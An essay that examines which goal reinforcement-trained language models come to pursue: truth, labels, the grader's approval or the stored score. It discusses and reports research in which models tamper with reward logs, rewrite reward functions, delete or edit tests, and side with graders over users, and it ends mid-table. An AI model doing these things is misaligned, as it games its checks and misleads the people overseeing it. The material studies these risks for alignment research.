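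A goal about the recorded score differs from the others because training can reinforce a model for changing that score, whatever it answered. Suppose a model answers a hard question sixteen times and is wrong every time. Twelve answers score 0, but the model changes the scores of the other four to 1 before the update. The average is then 0.25, so each of those four gets a push of +0.75. On an easy question where the other twelve answers had scored 1 without tampering, all sixteen would tie and the tampering would gain nothing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to analyse this kind of tampering.

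The distinction depends on how the developer has connected the software. If the training program reads its numbers from the log, editing the log beforehand counts as much as a right answer. If the developer uses the log to choose which version of the model to release, a model that edits the log might stay in use even though training never rewarded the edit.

Cohen's agent could find out that the log is irrelevant by changing it and seeing that its reward stayed the same. An answerer that never sees its reward can't do that, so it could go through all of training with a goal about the wrong file. If the developer displays a running score in the model's input, the model could aim at that number too. Cohen discusses an agent that plays a Mario game and watches the score at the bottom of the screen. He expects that if the agent were convinced it should maximise the score, it would try to control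 what it sees there.

### Whether a trained model asks what its reward means

The main objection is that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce an agent like Cohen's. His agent observes a reward, infers what caused it and plans to get more. A trained network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and may not reason about reward at all. The best-known version of this objection is *Reward is not the optimization target* by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, which argues that reward shapes a model's computations and need not become the model's goal. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea compares training to breeding dogs. If a breeder keeps choosing the dogs that do a trick best but never gives them treats, their descendants have no particular reason to want treats.

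The CoinRun agent supports the objection, because it never checked what earned its reward. Cohen regards this as a failure to form and test hypotheses, though he says the agent may have had no way to correct itself, since in some such experiments the agent no longer sees any reward. He expects such failures to limit what an agent can do, so that the most capable agents will be free of them. That seems right for agents that have to learn new tasks from their scores. But an answerer can be extremely capable because of what it learned in pretraining, without having to work out where its reward comes from.

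People are another apparent counterexample. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few of us aim for that. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can only test changes in real lives, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could practise on situations that haven't happened yet and correct a policy that would do badly in them. This reply is about better algorithms than evolution, and it applies to an answerer only if its training includes situations where the answer that scores highest is not the one the task calls for.

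Cohen also thinks part of the disagreement is about words. Where a critic would say that a chess program just wants to win, he would say that it believes reward comes from winning and has an enormous bias against any other explanation. He cares whether a system treats some observation as evidence about its goal and can interfere with that observation, which needn't be a reward in the technical sense. An assistant might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as such evidence, and then it could aim at receiving those words.

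A training algorithm that doesn't plan can still produce a model that uses reward as evidence. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. If the network has no input and the left lever has always been the rewarded one, it will keep choosing left after someone swaps the rewards, until further training changes its weights. A second network that sees its recent rewards as input, and whose levers are swapped often during training, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even when its weights no longer change. Researchers call this meta-learning. A language model that answers one question and stops is more like the first network, while one that sees its scores over a long series of questions is more like the second.

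Turner himself describes how an agent could come to care about reward. Someone who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then enjoys the pizza may strengthen the thought about reward along with the habit of eating pizza. Similarly, a model that reasons before it answers might write "the checker will accept this" and then get full reward. If this happens often, training could strengthen the habit of choosing answers because the checker will accept them. The model wouldn't need to see its reward or run an experiment, so this could happen even in models that Cohen's argument doesn't cover. But the resulting goal would be about whatever the model was thinking of, which might be the checker's verdict rather than any stored number.

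A more recent reply accepts that an agent learns from its reward what to value, but denies that it would therefore tamper. Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, compares reward signals to the light that reaches the eye. The brain uses that light to estimate how far away things are, but the estimate is about distance, not about light. In the same way, he argues, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to achieve. He writes mainly about natural minds and draws the consequence for AI at the end. If θ stands for whatever determines the hidden quantity, a rational agent keeps a probability for each possible θ,

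bₜ(θ) = P(θ | everything observed up to time t),

and chooses the action with the highest expected value. A signal that the agent has manufactured is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that it knows about. On this view, a model that writes a 1 next to its own peanut answer has learned nothing about whether the answer was good, so it has no reason to write it.

Cohen's agent also treats reward as evidence, but it takes seriously the possibility that the signal itself is what matters. If so, a manufactured signal isn't misleading. De Font-Reaulx's agent is safe from tampering only if it gives this possibility almost no weight from the start, which amounts to denying the third assumption. He also says that such an agent reaches the right values only if its evidence isn't systematically misleading. Trained on labels from 2005, it could leave its score alone and still wrongly learn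 that good answers advise keeping peanut away from infants.

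## The case that no single target is fixed

A model might answer questions well without aiming at the truth, the label, the grader's approval or the recorded score in particular. Training may only strengthen habits, or it may produce many small motives that together lead to high-scoring answers. A model might also have a goal even though nothing about the model determines which of the four the goal is about.

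### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's argument begins with what reward does to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the kind of training he has in mind, one answer changes the weights by

change = step size × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the answer more likely.

Reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier, and the formula gives the model no information that a reward exists. *Reward is not the optimization target* suggests calling it a "cognition-updater", since "reward" sounds like something a model would enjoy.

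In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about trash, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button causes the training updates. Pressing it would make further pressing more likely, but the robot has never learned to act for the sake of updates. It even has a reason not to press the button, because a robot that came to care about the button would stop putting trash away.

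Similarly, when a model earns reward for "start now", training strengthens whatever led to those words. That might include recalling the 2015 trial, noticing the infant's age and keeping answers short. Training strengthens a thought about the checker only if that thought contributed to the answer.

A common objection is that training selects for models that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. This reply works only while reward and the thing that accompanies it coincide. On questions with false labels, the true answer is not the rewarded one, so the objection again counts against a goal of truth.

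### What Turner kept and what he revised

By 2025, models often passed programming tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program. Many people called this reward hacking and thought it refuted Turner's essay. His reply, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that the phrase covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

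He still defends two conceptual claims: that a trained system isn't by definition pursuing reward, and that reward functions in realistic training don't represent goals. He also predicts that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal. As evidence for this prediction, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks they could game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Anthropic presents the same study as an investigation of how specification gaming could develop into more concerning behaviour. Both readings are fair, since the tampering was rare but did occur.

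Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a goal of reward would have to form early in training, before the system had learned what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training can strengthen. They may also have been trained on claims that clever AI systems always chase reward, and start to do so because they believe they are clever AI systems. He also thinks developers could easily produce such a goal on purpose, perhaps just by asking for it.

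He still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He says that to prove him wrong, a model from ordinary training would have to choose getting more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it couldn't do both, and do so across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

For a question-answering model, this prediction counts against a goal about the recorded score but has much less bearing on goals about the truth, the labels or the grader's approval. A model that tells a paediatrician whatever she already believes is gaming the specification, so Turner could expect many such models without changing his view.

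One commenter on Turner's reply sees no practical difference between the two behaviours except in the rare case where a model can overwrite the number in memory. Another answers that the difference should change a developer's plans, because if a model pursues its reward, protecting the reward function matters more and there is less reason to worry that the model has picked up some unrelated goal.

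A third commenter thinks that OpenAI's o3 model "wants" to solve the task, but that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, so tampering with the tests can count as solving it. The commenter doubts that o3 would seize its own reward signal. A goal of solving the task in this sense would fall somewhere between the truth and the verdict.

It can also be hard to tell reward tampering from specification gaming. Commenters discussed a model that was told to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to show zero. The model tampered with its reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but only gamed the specification if the timer is an input to that function, like a camera.

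### A mixture of narrow motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "optimal kludge", a possibility that fits Turner's picture well. An optimal kludge is a set of motives that together earn the highest reward on the training tasks, though none would earn full reward alone. Some motives matter only when a certain feature is present, such as a faulty test, and others are active only in certain contexts. For example, Anthropic researchers found a model that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved as intended in chat.

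An answerer's kludge might look like this:

| Kind of question | Narrow motive | What the motive tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | redo the calculation and compare | the truth |
| Questions in the style of an old exam | give the answer such exams print | the label |
| Open-ended advice | sound thorough and reassuring | the verdict |

This model's accuracy goal would have no single target, just as a person who speaks Spanish at home and English at work has no single language. But a parent's question about how much peanut to give a six-month-old, and how often, could trigger all three motives at once. The model's answer would then depend on how strong each motive was, which might change with the wording of the question.

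Varied training is thought to work against such mixtures. When the model has no special habit for a kind of question but can tell what would score well, training strengthens the general motive that led it to use that knowledge. If training covers 200 kinds of question equally, a habit that helps with one kind gets stronger on 0.5% of the questions, while a motive that helps with all of them can get stronger every time. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising each passage. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simplified mathematical model of training, also suggests that variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

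But the variety of questions matters less than the number of ways they are graded. A developer might have thousands of topics but only three ways of scoring answers, so three motives, one for each, could be enough. Habits also tend to be faster than working out from scratch what would score well. Variety does favour general motives, but it doesn't determine which one the model learns. Trying to be right is as general as trying to please the grader, and a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalises well, though it has nothing to do with reward.

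A model could score highly in training with a single motive or with a kludge, a set of motives tuned to the training tasks, but the two might lead to different behavior when the model has unusual opportunities. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a competent model with one coherent goal of reward would find creative new ways to pursue it, while a kludge probably wouldn't produce a competent new strategy.

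### Whether the model plans, and whether it can change its grading

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separated two questions in a comment on *Physics of RL*. One is whether a model plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the grading process as part of the world that it can change, or acts as if that process were fixed. His example is a powerful agent that someone builds to improve their health, with a reward calculated from their heart rate, sleep and steps. Each combination of answers can end badly:

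| | Acts as if grading is fixed | Treats grading as changeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | plans to force the user to exercise constantly, so the readings stay high | plans to take over its own reward signal and defend it |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | happens to pressure the user, scores well and does it more and more | happens to alter its reward signal, scores well and does it more and more |

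For a model to have any of the four targets as a goal in the behavioural sense, it has to anticipate what its answers will achieve, even if only one step ahead. If a model writes "keep peanut out" only because training made those words likely after questions about infants, the answer matches the 2005 label, but the model didn't choose it because it matched. Saying that the model aims at the label would be misleading.

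A system can respond to its reward without anticipating anything. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a critique of Turner's essay, points out that a one-line rule could replace a network that learns to change levers after a few failures. The rule repeats the last action if recent rewards total more than five and otherwise switches to the other.

The differences between the four targets also depend partly on whether the model treats grading as something it can change. If a model plans ahead but acts as if grading were fixed, a goal about the verdict and a goal about the recorded score always lead to the same answer, as long as the software copies each verdict faithfully. They differ only if the model considers changing the software. Similarly, a model will try to persuade the paediatrician only if it sees her beliefs as changeable. Changing the grading would achieve nothing for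 a model that aims at the truth or the label, but this matters only if the model realises that it could change the grading.

*Physics of RL* leaves open how a reward-seeking model thinks of reward, as its author explained in a reply to Byrnes. The model might consider what the grader wants, what will change its weights or what number is stored at a certain place in memory. A theory can therefore predict reward-seeking without specifying whether the goal is about the grader's verdict or the recorded score. Redwood Research similarly expects the boundaries between such goals to be blurry in real models.

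The models' reasoning doesn't make the distinction either. In one example from OpenAI, a model deciding how to answer a survey used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Turner adds that a model that writes "to get higher reward" may want reward for itself or as a means to something else. It may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text.

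After release, a model usually has no reward to aim at. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes objected in 2025 to saying that o3 "reward-hacked" when it cheated on a customer's task. If the customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and the model deletes the tests, it isn't scoring highly by any measure, including how well it followed the customer's instructions. Cheating may have earned reward in training, or training may have produced a general ruthlessness that scored well without cheating. Once the model is in use, a goal about "the score" has to become a goal about something else, and training may not determine what.

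### The frog and the fly

Philosophers discuss this problem in a simpler case, the frog. A frog snaps at flies, but also at other small dark things that move past it. The state of its visual system that triggers the snap could mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

In teleosemantics, a family of theories, a state's function determines what it means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains the standard version, in which a state's function is whatever it did that led natural selection to favour it. The frog's state helped its ancestors eat, which suggests that it means "fly". But it did so by responding to small dark moving things, nearly all of which were flies, so it could also mean "small dark moving thing". The history of what frogs caught is the same under either description. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that functions therefore leave content indeterminate, as *Making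 AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts.

An answerer has a longer chain. The truth influences what experts believe, experts write the labels, the label guides the verdict, and the verdict becomes a number. Suppose a state inside the model becomes active when it has found an answer worth giving, and suppose the four items agreed on every training question. Then

P(state active | answer true) = P(state active | answer matches label),

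and likewise for the verdict and the score. Any statistic or selection history stated in terms of one item holds equally for the others. In the CoinRun experiment, researchers could find out what the agent was after by moving the coin. The philosophical worry is that, for some models, there is nothing further to find out.

Replacing the fly with a pellet doesn't obviously show what the frog's target is. A frog that snaps at the pellet may have correctly detected a small dark thing or mistaken the pellet for a fly. Likewise, an answerer that writes "keep peanut out" may have matched the label as intended or tried and failed to tell the truth. We can always keep the proposed goal and change the beliefs we attribute to the model to fit its answer.

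The philosopher Karen Neander replies that a perceptual state represents whatever feature of the environment it has the function of responding to. The frog's state therefore represents small, dark, moving objects. It isn't clear what her answer implies for a language model, which responds only to text. The model's state might represent answers that read like those in textbooks, which isn't quite any of the four targets.

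*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that mutations are random, while training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This difference might make training easier to interpret than evolution. In reinforcement learning, the update uses one particular copy of the recorded score, so one could argue that the model's goal must be about that number. But by that reasoning, every network trained by reinforcement learning would have a goal about a stored number, including the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. A theory that gives every model the same target can't help predict what a particular model will do.

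### Dictionaries that make every answer true

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, more radically, that making sentences true can't determine what their words refer to. His argument applies to Christiano and colleagues' reporters. The direct translator's dictionary has to link words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor's network, and training favours dictionaries that make people's answers true.

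To see why, take a dictionary that works and shuffle the items in the network by some rule π. Let each word now refer to the shuffled version of what it referred to before. If c is a named item and P is the set of items with some property, then

π(c) is in π(P) exactly when c is in P.

Every sentence keeps its truth value, although the words refer to different things. Even ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and no number of further answers can rule any of them out.

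These shuffles are harmless in a reporter because they give the same answers. Dictionaries that agree with the right one only on the training questions give wrong answers on others. Suppose a lamp in the vault was on in every training scenario where the diamond was safe, and off in the others. A reporter could link "the diamond is safe" to the predictor's representation of the lamp, and would then say the diamond was safe after a theft that left the lamp on.

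In principle, a reporter could work out what a person would say and then build a dictionary that makes those statements true. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard formal logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, and his proof shows how to construct one. This reporter's answers would always be true by its own dictionary, but it would still tell people whatever they already believed. Rewarding a model for saying true things is therefore not enough unless the words keep their intended meanings.

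More varied questions would distinguish the lamp from the diamond, because accidental correlations rarely last, and a preference for simple dictionaries would count against elaborate ones. Another reply to Putnam is that words get their meaning partly from causes. "Diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds affect how people use the word. Putnam objected that this claim about causes is only another sentence to reinterpret. But the causal connection exists however anyone interprets the sentence, and researchers can test for it in a neural network by changing the predictor's representation of the diamond, but not of the lamp, and seeing whether the report changes.

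History can also help settle what a representation refers to. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Researchers could similarly record when a representation first appeared in training and which data produced it. They could also train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the inside of networks, so that its answers depend on the network's structure, but the reporter would also learn those experts' mistakes.

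### What would count as a determinate target

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating a goal representation's syntax, roughly its form, from its semantics, roughly what it is about. A model could have a clear inner state that guides its choices even if no single description of what that state is about is correct. Predicting behaviour requires only that one target predict the model's choices much better than the others when they favour different answers, and that the model represent that their answers differ.

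The second condition limits which beliefs we can attribute to the model. An animal that stops snapping at pellets after tasting a few seems to be after food. If it never stops, we have no reason to describe its target more specifically than "small dark things". Similarly, if a model can explain the 2015 trial but still answers "keep peanut out" when told that the answer key dates from 2005, a mistaken belief about infants does not explain its answer.

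A test could distinguish the four targets by giving each a different answer. Suppose a model has accurate information about all four: the evidence favours giving a child peanut now, the stored label is to wait until age three, the grader approves only of seeing a specialist first, and a faulty program records full marks for any answer that ends in the word "monitor". The researchers then change which kind of answer goes with which target and repeat the test on other subjects, so that a tendency to recommend specialists isn't mistaken for a goal. Choosing at random would match each target about 25% of the time. A model that matched the grader's preference on 90% of questions in every subject would have a fairly determinate target. One that matched the label on exam questions and the grader in conversation would have a mixture, and one whose choices changed with small differences in wording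 would have nothing worth calling a target.

Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 have part of this structure. In one version, documents tell the model that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, but that a fictional European law requires ordinary loops. The model has to choose between them. According to OpenAI's description, the conflict is needed because a model told only what graders reward may use more list comprehensions just because it has read about them. This test can show that a model follows the grader over another authority, but a further contrast is needed to show whether the model's goal is the grader's approval or the resulting score.

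Some researchers would not accept even a clean result as final. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside the model. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher considers the common view that o3, late in its training, was just seeking reward on the episode. The researcher's own interpretation is "we can't tell what it is", which leaves open that o3 had a definite goal nobody has identified yet.

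A definite target could also change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* expects models' motives to develop while people use the models, especially once models can remember more, communicate with each other and influence their own learning. It adds that reflection may turn out to be the main cause of those motives. If a model has separate habits for exams and conversations, reflecting on the inconsistency might lead it to adopt one standard for both, and its training may not have determined which.

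## Which target the training data favour when the candidates disagree

Training can favour one target over another even if it never fully determines which one the model adopts. The data can create such a preference only through questions on which the truth, the label, the verdict and the recorded score disagree. The strength of the preference depends on how many of these questions there are and how hard the disagreements are to predict.

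### Ten thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains an answerer on 10,000 yes-or-no medical questions. Of the labels, 200 are wrong because of random slips and another 200 because the labellers relied on the 2005 textbook. The other 9,600 are right. No model can predict the random slips, so the best guess on those questions is still the true answer. A model that aims at the truth therefore matches 9,600 labels, or 96%, while one that aims at the labels also reproduces the 200 textbook errors and matches 98%.

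In imitation training, this advantage shows up in the loss. Suppose both models are calibrated, so the first gives its answers a probability of 0.96 and the second gives its answers 0.98. If the model's answer differs from the label on a fraction e of the questions, the average loss per question in bits is

H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

which is 0.2423 at 4% and 0.1414 at 2%. Over 10,000 questions, the difference adds up to about 1,009 bits.

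Whether that is a lot depends on how many bits it takes to describe the labellers' mistakes. If training selects the model with the shortest total description, counting both the model and the labels it fails to predict, then it favours the labels over the truth when describing the mistakes takes fewer than 1,009 bits, or 126 characters of plain text at eight bits per character. The instruction "On food allergy, answer as an American paediatric textbook of 2005 would" has 72 characters, and a model that learned in pretraining what such textbooks contained might need little more than that. But if the 200 errors came from 40 unrelated misconceptions, only about 25 bits, or three characters, would be available to describe each one, and training would probably favour the truth.

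Nobody knows how many bits a real network needs for such an instruction, and Krestnikov's small models did not favour the more compact of two rules. The labels' advantage is easier to calculate. With ten times as many questions and the same error rates, it is ten times as large, but the instruction stays the same length. With only 2 systematic errors among the 10,000 questions, the advantage shrinks to about 11 bits.

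A model can also get part of the benefit without learning what the labellers believed. Suppose the 200 systematic errors are half of 400 questions about food allergy, and all the random slips fall elsewhere. A model that has learned only that labels on this subject are unreliable can give both answers a probability of 0.5 on those questions and be more confident on the rest. This saves about 620 of the 1,009 bits. The model would give uncertain answers about peanuts, but it wouldn't have learned to give the old advice.

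Now suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning, with a grader that compares each answer with the label. The grader misreads double negatives, so on 100 questions with correct labels it predictably rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one. For each target, the table shows how many answers the grader would accept from a model that aimed perfectly at that target.

| Kind of question | Number | Aims at truth | Aims at labels | Aims at verdict |
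|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Random label error | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systematic label error | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Grader rejects a correct label | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Share accepted | | 95% | 97% | 98% |

Under the simplified growth formula for pleasing the grader, a verdict-seeking pattern that starts with a thousandth of truth-telling's influence catches up when the amount of training, T, reaches about 230. If it starts equally far behind a label-matching pattern, it catches up at about 690, because its advantage over label-matching is one point instead of three.

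The advantage of aiming for the grader's verdict also depends on how well the model predicts the grader's mistakes. This target scores higher than matching the labels only if more than half of the predicted mistakes are real. If the model expects mistakes on 300 questions and is right about only 100 of them, it gains 100 answers and loses 200 compared with matching the labels, and its score falls to 96%.

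Rare disagreements are also a problem because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the models' original training text, the models learned to switch when it was better to do so in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing habit and did worse than no training. By analogy, an answerer that almost never writes "keep peanut out" might finish training without learning that the grader would have accepted it.

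However, what an agent learns in one case can also carry over to others. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Whether a particular decision improved depended on whether the run as a whole had started to learn the switch. How often the agent had tried the hammer at that decision barely predicted the improvement. An answerer that learns to repeat its labellers' errors about allergy might therefore repeat their errors about vitamins, even if it never did so during training.

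### When two targets earn the same

The table omits the recorded score because it ties with the verdict at 98%. Unless the model can alter a number, as in the log file case, the choice between the two depends on the implicit prior.

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning, published a simple model of such ties in July 2026. Each pattern i has a strength θᵢ, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to e^θᵢ. Training changes the strengths by

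change in θᵢ ∝ pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward),

where rᵢ is the reward that the pattern earns. Two patterns with the same reward have the same number in the brackets. The more probable one still gets the bigger push, because the model tries it more often, and this makes it more probable again.

For example, suppose a model aims at the verdict on 2% of its attempts and at the recorded score on 1%, and that these attempts always succeed while the other 97% fail. If training follows the equation smoothly, then by the time failures are down to 1%, the model aims at the verdict on about 97% of attempts and at the score on about 2%. The ratio has grown from two to one to about fifty to one, although the two targets were always rewarded equally. The simplified growth formula would have kept the ratio at two to one. Under both, the target that starts ahead stays ahead, but whether its lead grows, and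 by how much, depends on details of how training works.

In practice, training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled answers, so chance affects the result. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions with equal probabilities, different runs came to favour different actions, depending on what the model sampled early on. Small batches and large training steps made this more common. Two developers with the same data and starting model could therefore train models with different targets.

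Pretraining text might initially favour the grader's verdict over the recorded score, since people probably write more about impressing teachers than about altering the numbers in a gradebook. Training a language model on large amounts of code and training logs, though, gives it more practice at thinking about stored numbers. The simple model used here also covers only one task at a time, and Geodesic says it doesn't prove that language models behave this way.

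A head start matters less when the rewards differ. In another of Geodesic's simulations, doing the task properly earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80% of the cases, while an exploit always earned 1. A model that started out rarely using the exploit first learned to do the task properly, then switched to the exploit after enough further training. The simulation suggests that if a grader made predictable mistakes, an answerer that started out honest would stay honest for a while but eventually learn to exploit them.

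### Traits that spread without being rewarded

So far, the comparison has been between models that hit one target perfectly. Real training begins with a model that hits none of them perfectly and strengthens whatever its better answers have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of some characteristic in a population. Here, the population is the answers a model might give, and a trait is any property that researchers can score, such as whether an answer agrees with the user. Let s be an answer's trait score, and let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

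change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s).

The covariance is positive if answers that become more likely tend to have more of the trait. The other term accounts for changes in the same answer's score during training, which can happen if s measures the model's internal activations. If s depends only on the text of the question and answer, the score is fixed and only the covariance remains.

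Suppose 20% of a model's answers about infants advise parents to delay giving peanut, and one training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the other 80% become 0.95 times as likely. Let ω be the factor by which an answer's probability changes, and let s be 1 if the answer advises delay and 0 otherwise. The average of ω × s is 0.24, and the product of the two averages is 1 × 0.2, or 0.2. The covariance is the difference, 0.04, which equals the rise in the share of answers that advise delay, from 20% to 24%.

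The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever caused the change in probabilities. It shows that a trait can spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that training strengthens for other reasons. For example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they had floppy ears too. As long as the truth, the label and the verdict agree, the tendencies to follow each of them all have the same covariance with ω.

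Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gave it arithmetic problems, such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four answer options. Except in one set of runs, each prompt also included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

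Each run took 100 training steps, with 16 new questions per step and eight answers per question. To test whether the model had learned to follow hints, the researchers used 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint pointed to it than when the hint pointed to another wrong option.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect was close to zero. A hint that is right 25% of the time carries no information, because a random choice among four options is right just as often. The change predicted by the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over three runs.

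In this experiment, the labels and the grader were perfect. A model that did the arithmetic would have scored 100%, while one that followed the hints, which were right half the time, would have scored about 50%. The reward favoured the truth, but training still produced a model that followed the hints. Following them did beat guessing, and a very small model can presumably learn to copy a letter sooner than it can learn to multiply. Once it copies nearly every time, it produces few calculated answers for training to strengthen.

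A model can learn an easy target instead of a harder one that would eventually bring more reward. A question-answering model might similarly learn to rely on clues to what a labeller believes, such as old-fashioned wording in a question. The experiment didn't include a larger model that could already do the sums, which would have needed the hints less.

A second experiment applied the equation to internal features of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model while it trained on arithmetic word problems. Features that were initially more active in rewarded answers generally became stronger, and those more active in unrewarded answers generally became weaker. These changes levelled off after three to five steps, although accuracy kept improving. To keep the trait scores fixed, the researchers froze the part of the network where they measured them. That part also changes in ordinary training, so it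 would be harder to tell whether a model had started to use its representation of truth more or had just moved it.

Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. It requires the model's probabilities before and after a step. Predicting where a training run will end would also require knowing how the covariance changes during the run.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

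The models above can suggest which target to expect, but can't show which one a particular training run produced. Højmark and colleagues investigated this by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They had to measure behaviour because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

They instil the beliefs by training the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. A separate copy of the model trains on each set. Each party's preference gets about 4,600 documents and the same amount of text. The documents never describe an AI model adapting to these preferences, because the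 copies could then imitate it. They didn't put the claims in a prompt, which would have been easier, because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise the test.

Early attempts taught each copy the preference of only one party, and they failed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it used list comprehensions. Because the model attributed one party's preference to another, every party seemed to have about the same influence. Making the parties disagree blocks that inference.

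The measure compares the two copies. Let R be the share of a copy's programs that use a given style. The gap is

logit R(grader prefers the style, rival opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes it, rival prefers it),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the rival. Logits help because a style that a model already uses 90% of the time has little room to rise. A change from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does a change from 90% to 96.4%, so both count as 1.1 on this scale.

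Højmark and colleagues used three style choices that have no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping on them. They set the grader's preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against the fictional European law, which they included because they expected it to have little influence.

#### Models whose target the researchers knew

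A test like this could favour the grader whichever model it was applied to, so the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. When the rival was the user, the version trained to please the grader differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies in its use of list comprehensions.

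The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing, because on three other sets of coding tasks it leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and users disagreed. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its target least thoroughly. This version had still moved towards the user compared with the original. The test therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at ranking the parties exactly.

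They also tried two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. This is reward hacking, which a model can do without thinking about reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the opposite case, a model that seeks reward but behaves well, because it could cheat and decides not to when a grader would probably notice. The reward hackers were still more sensitive to what the grader wanted. On list comprehensions, the average difference between copies in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned more strongly from its training.

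#### Four stages of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader over each rival grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

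The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two other sets. The researchers found that it wasn't explained by later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents or having more chances to recall them while reasoning, or by several other explanations they looked into.

They then replaced the style choices with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool it needs for the job. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

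| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
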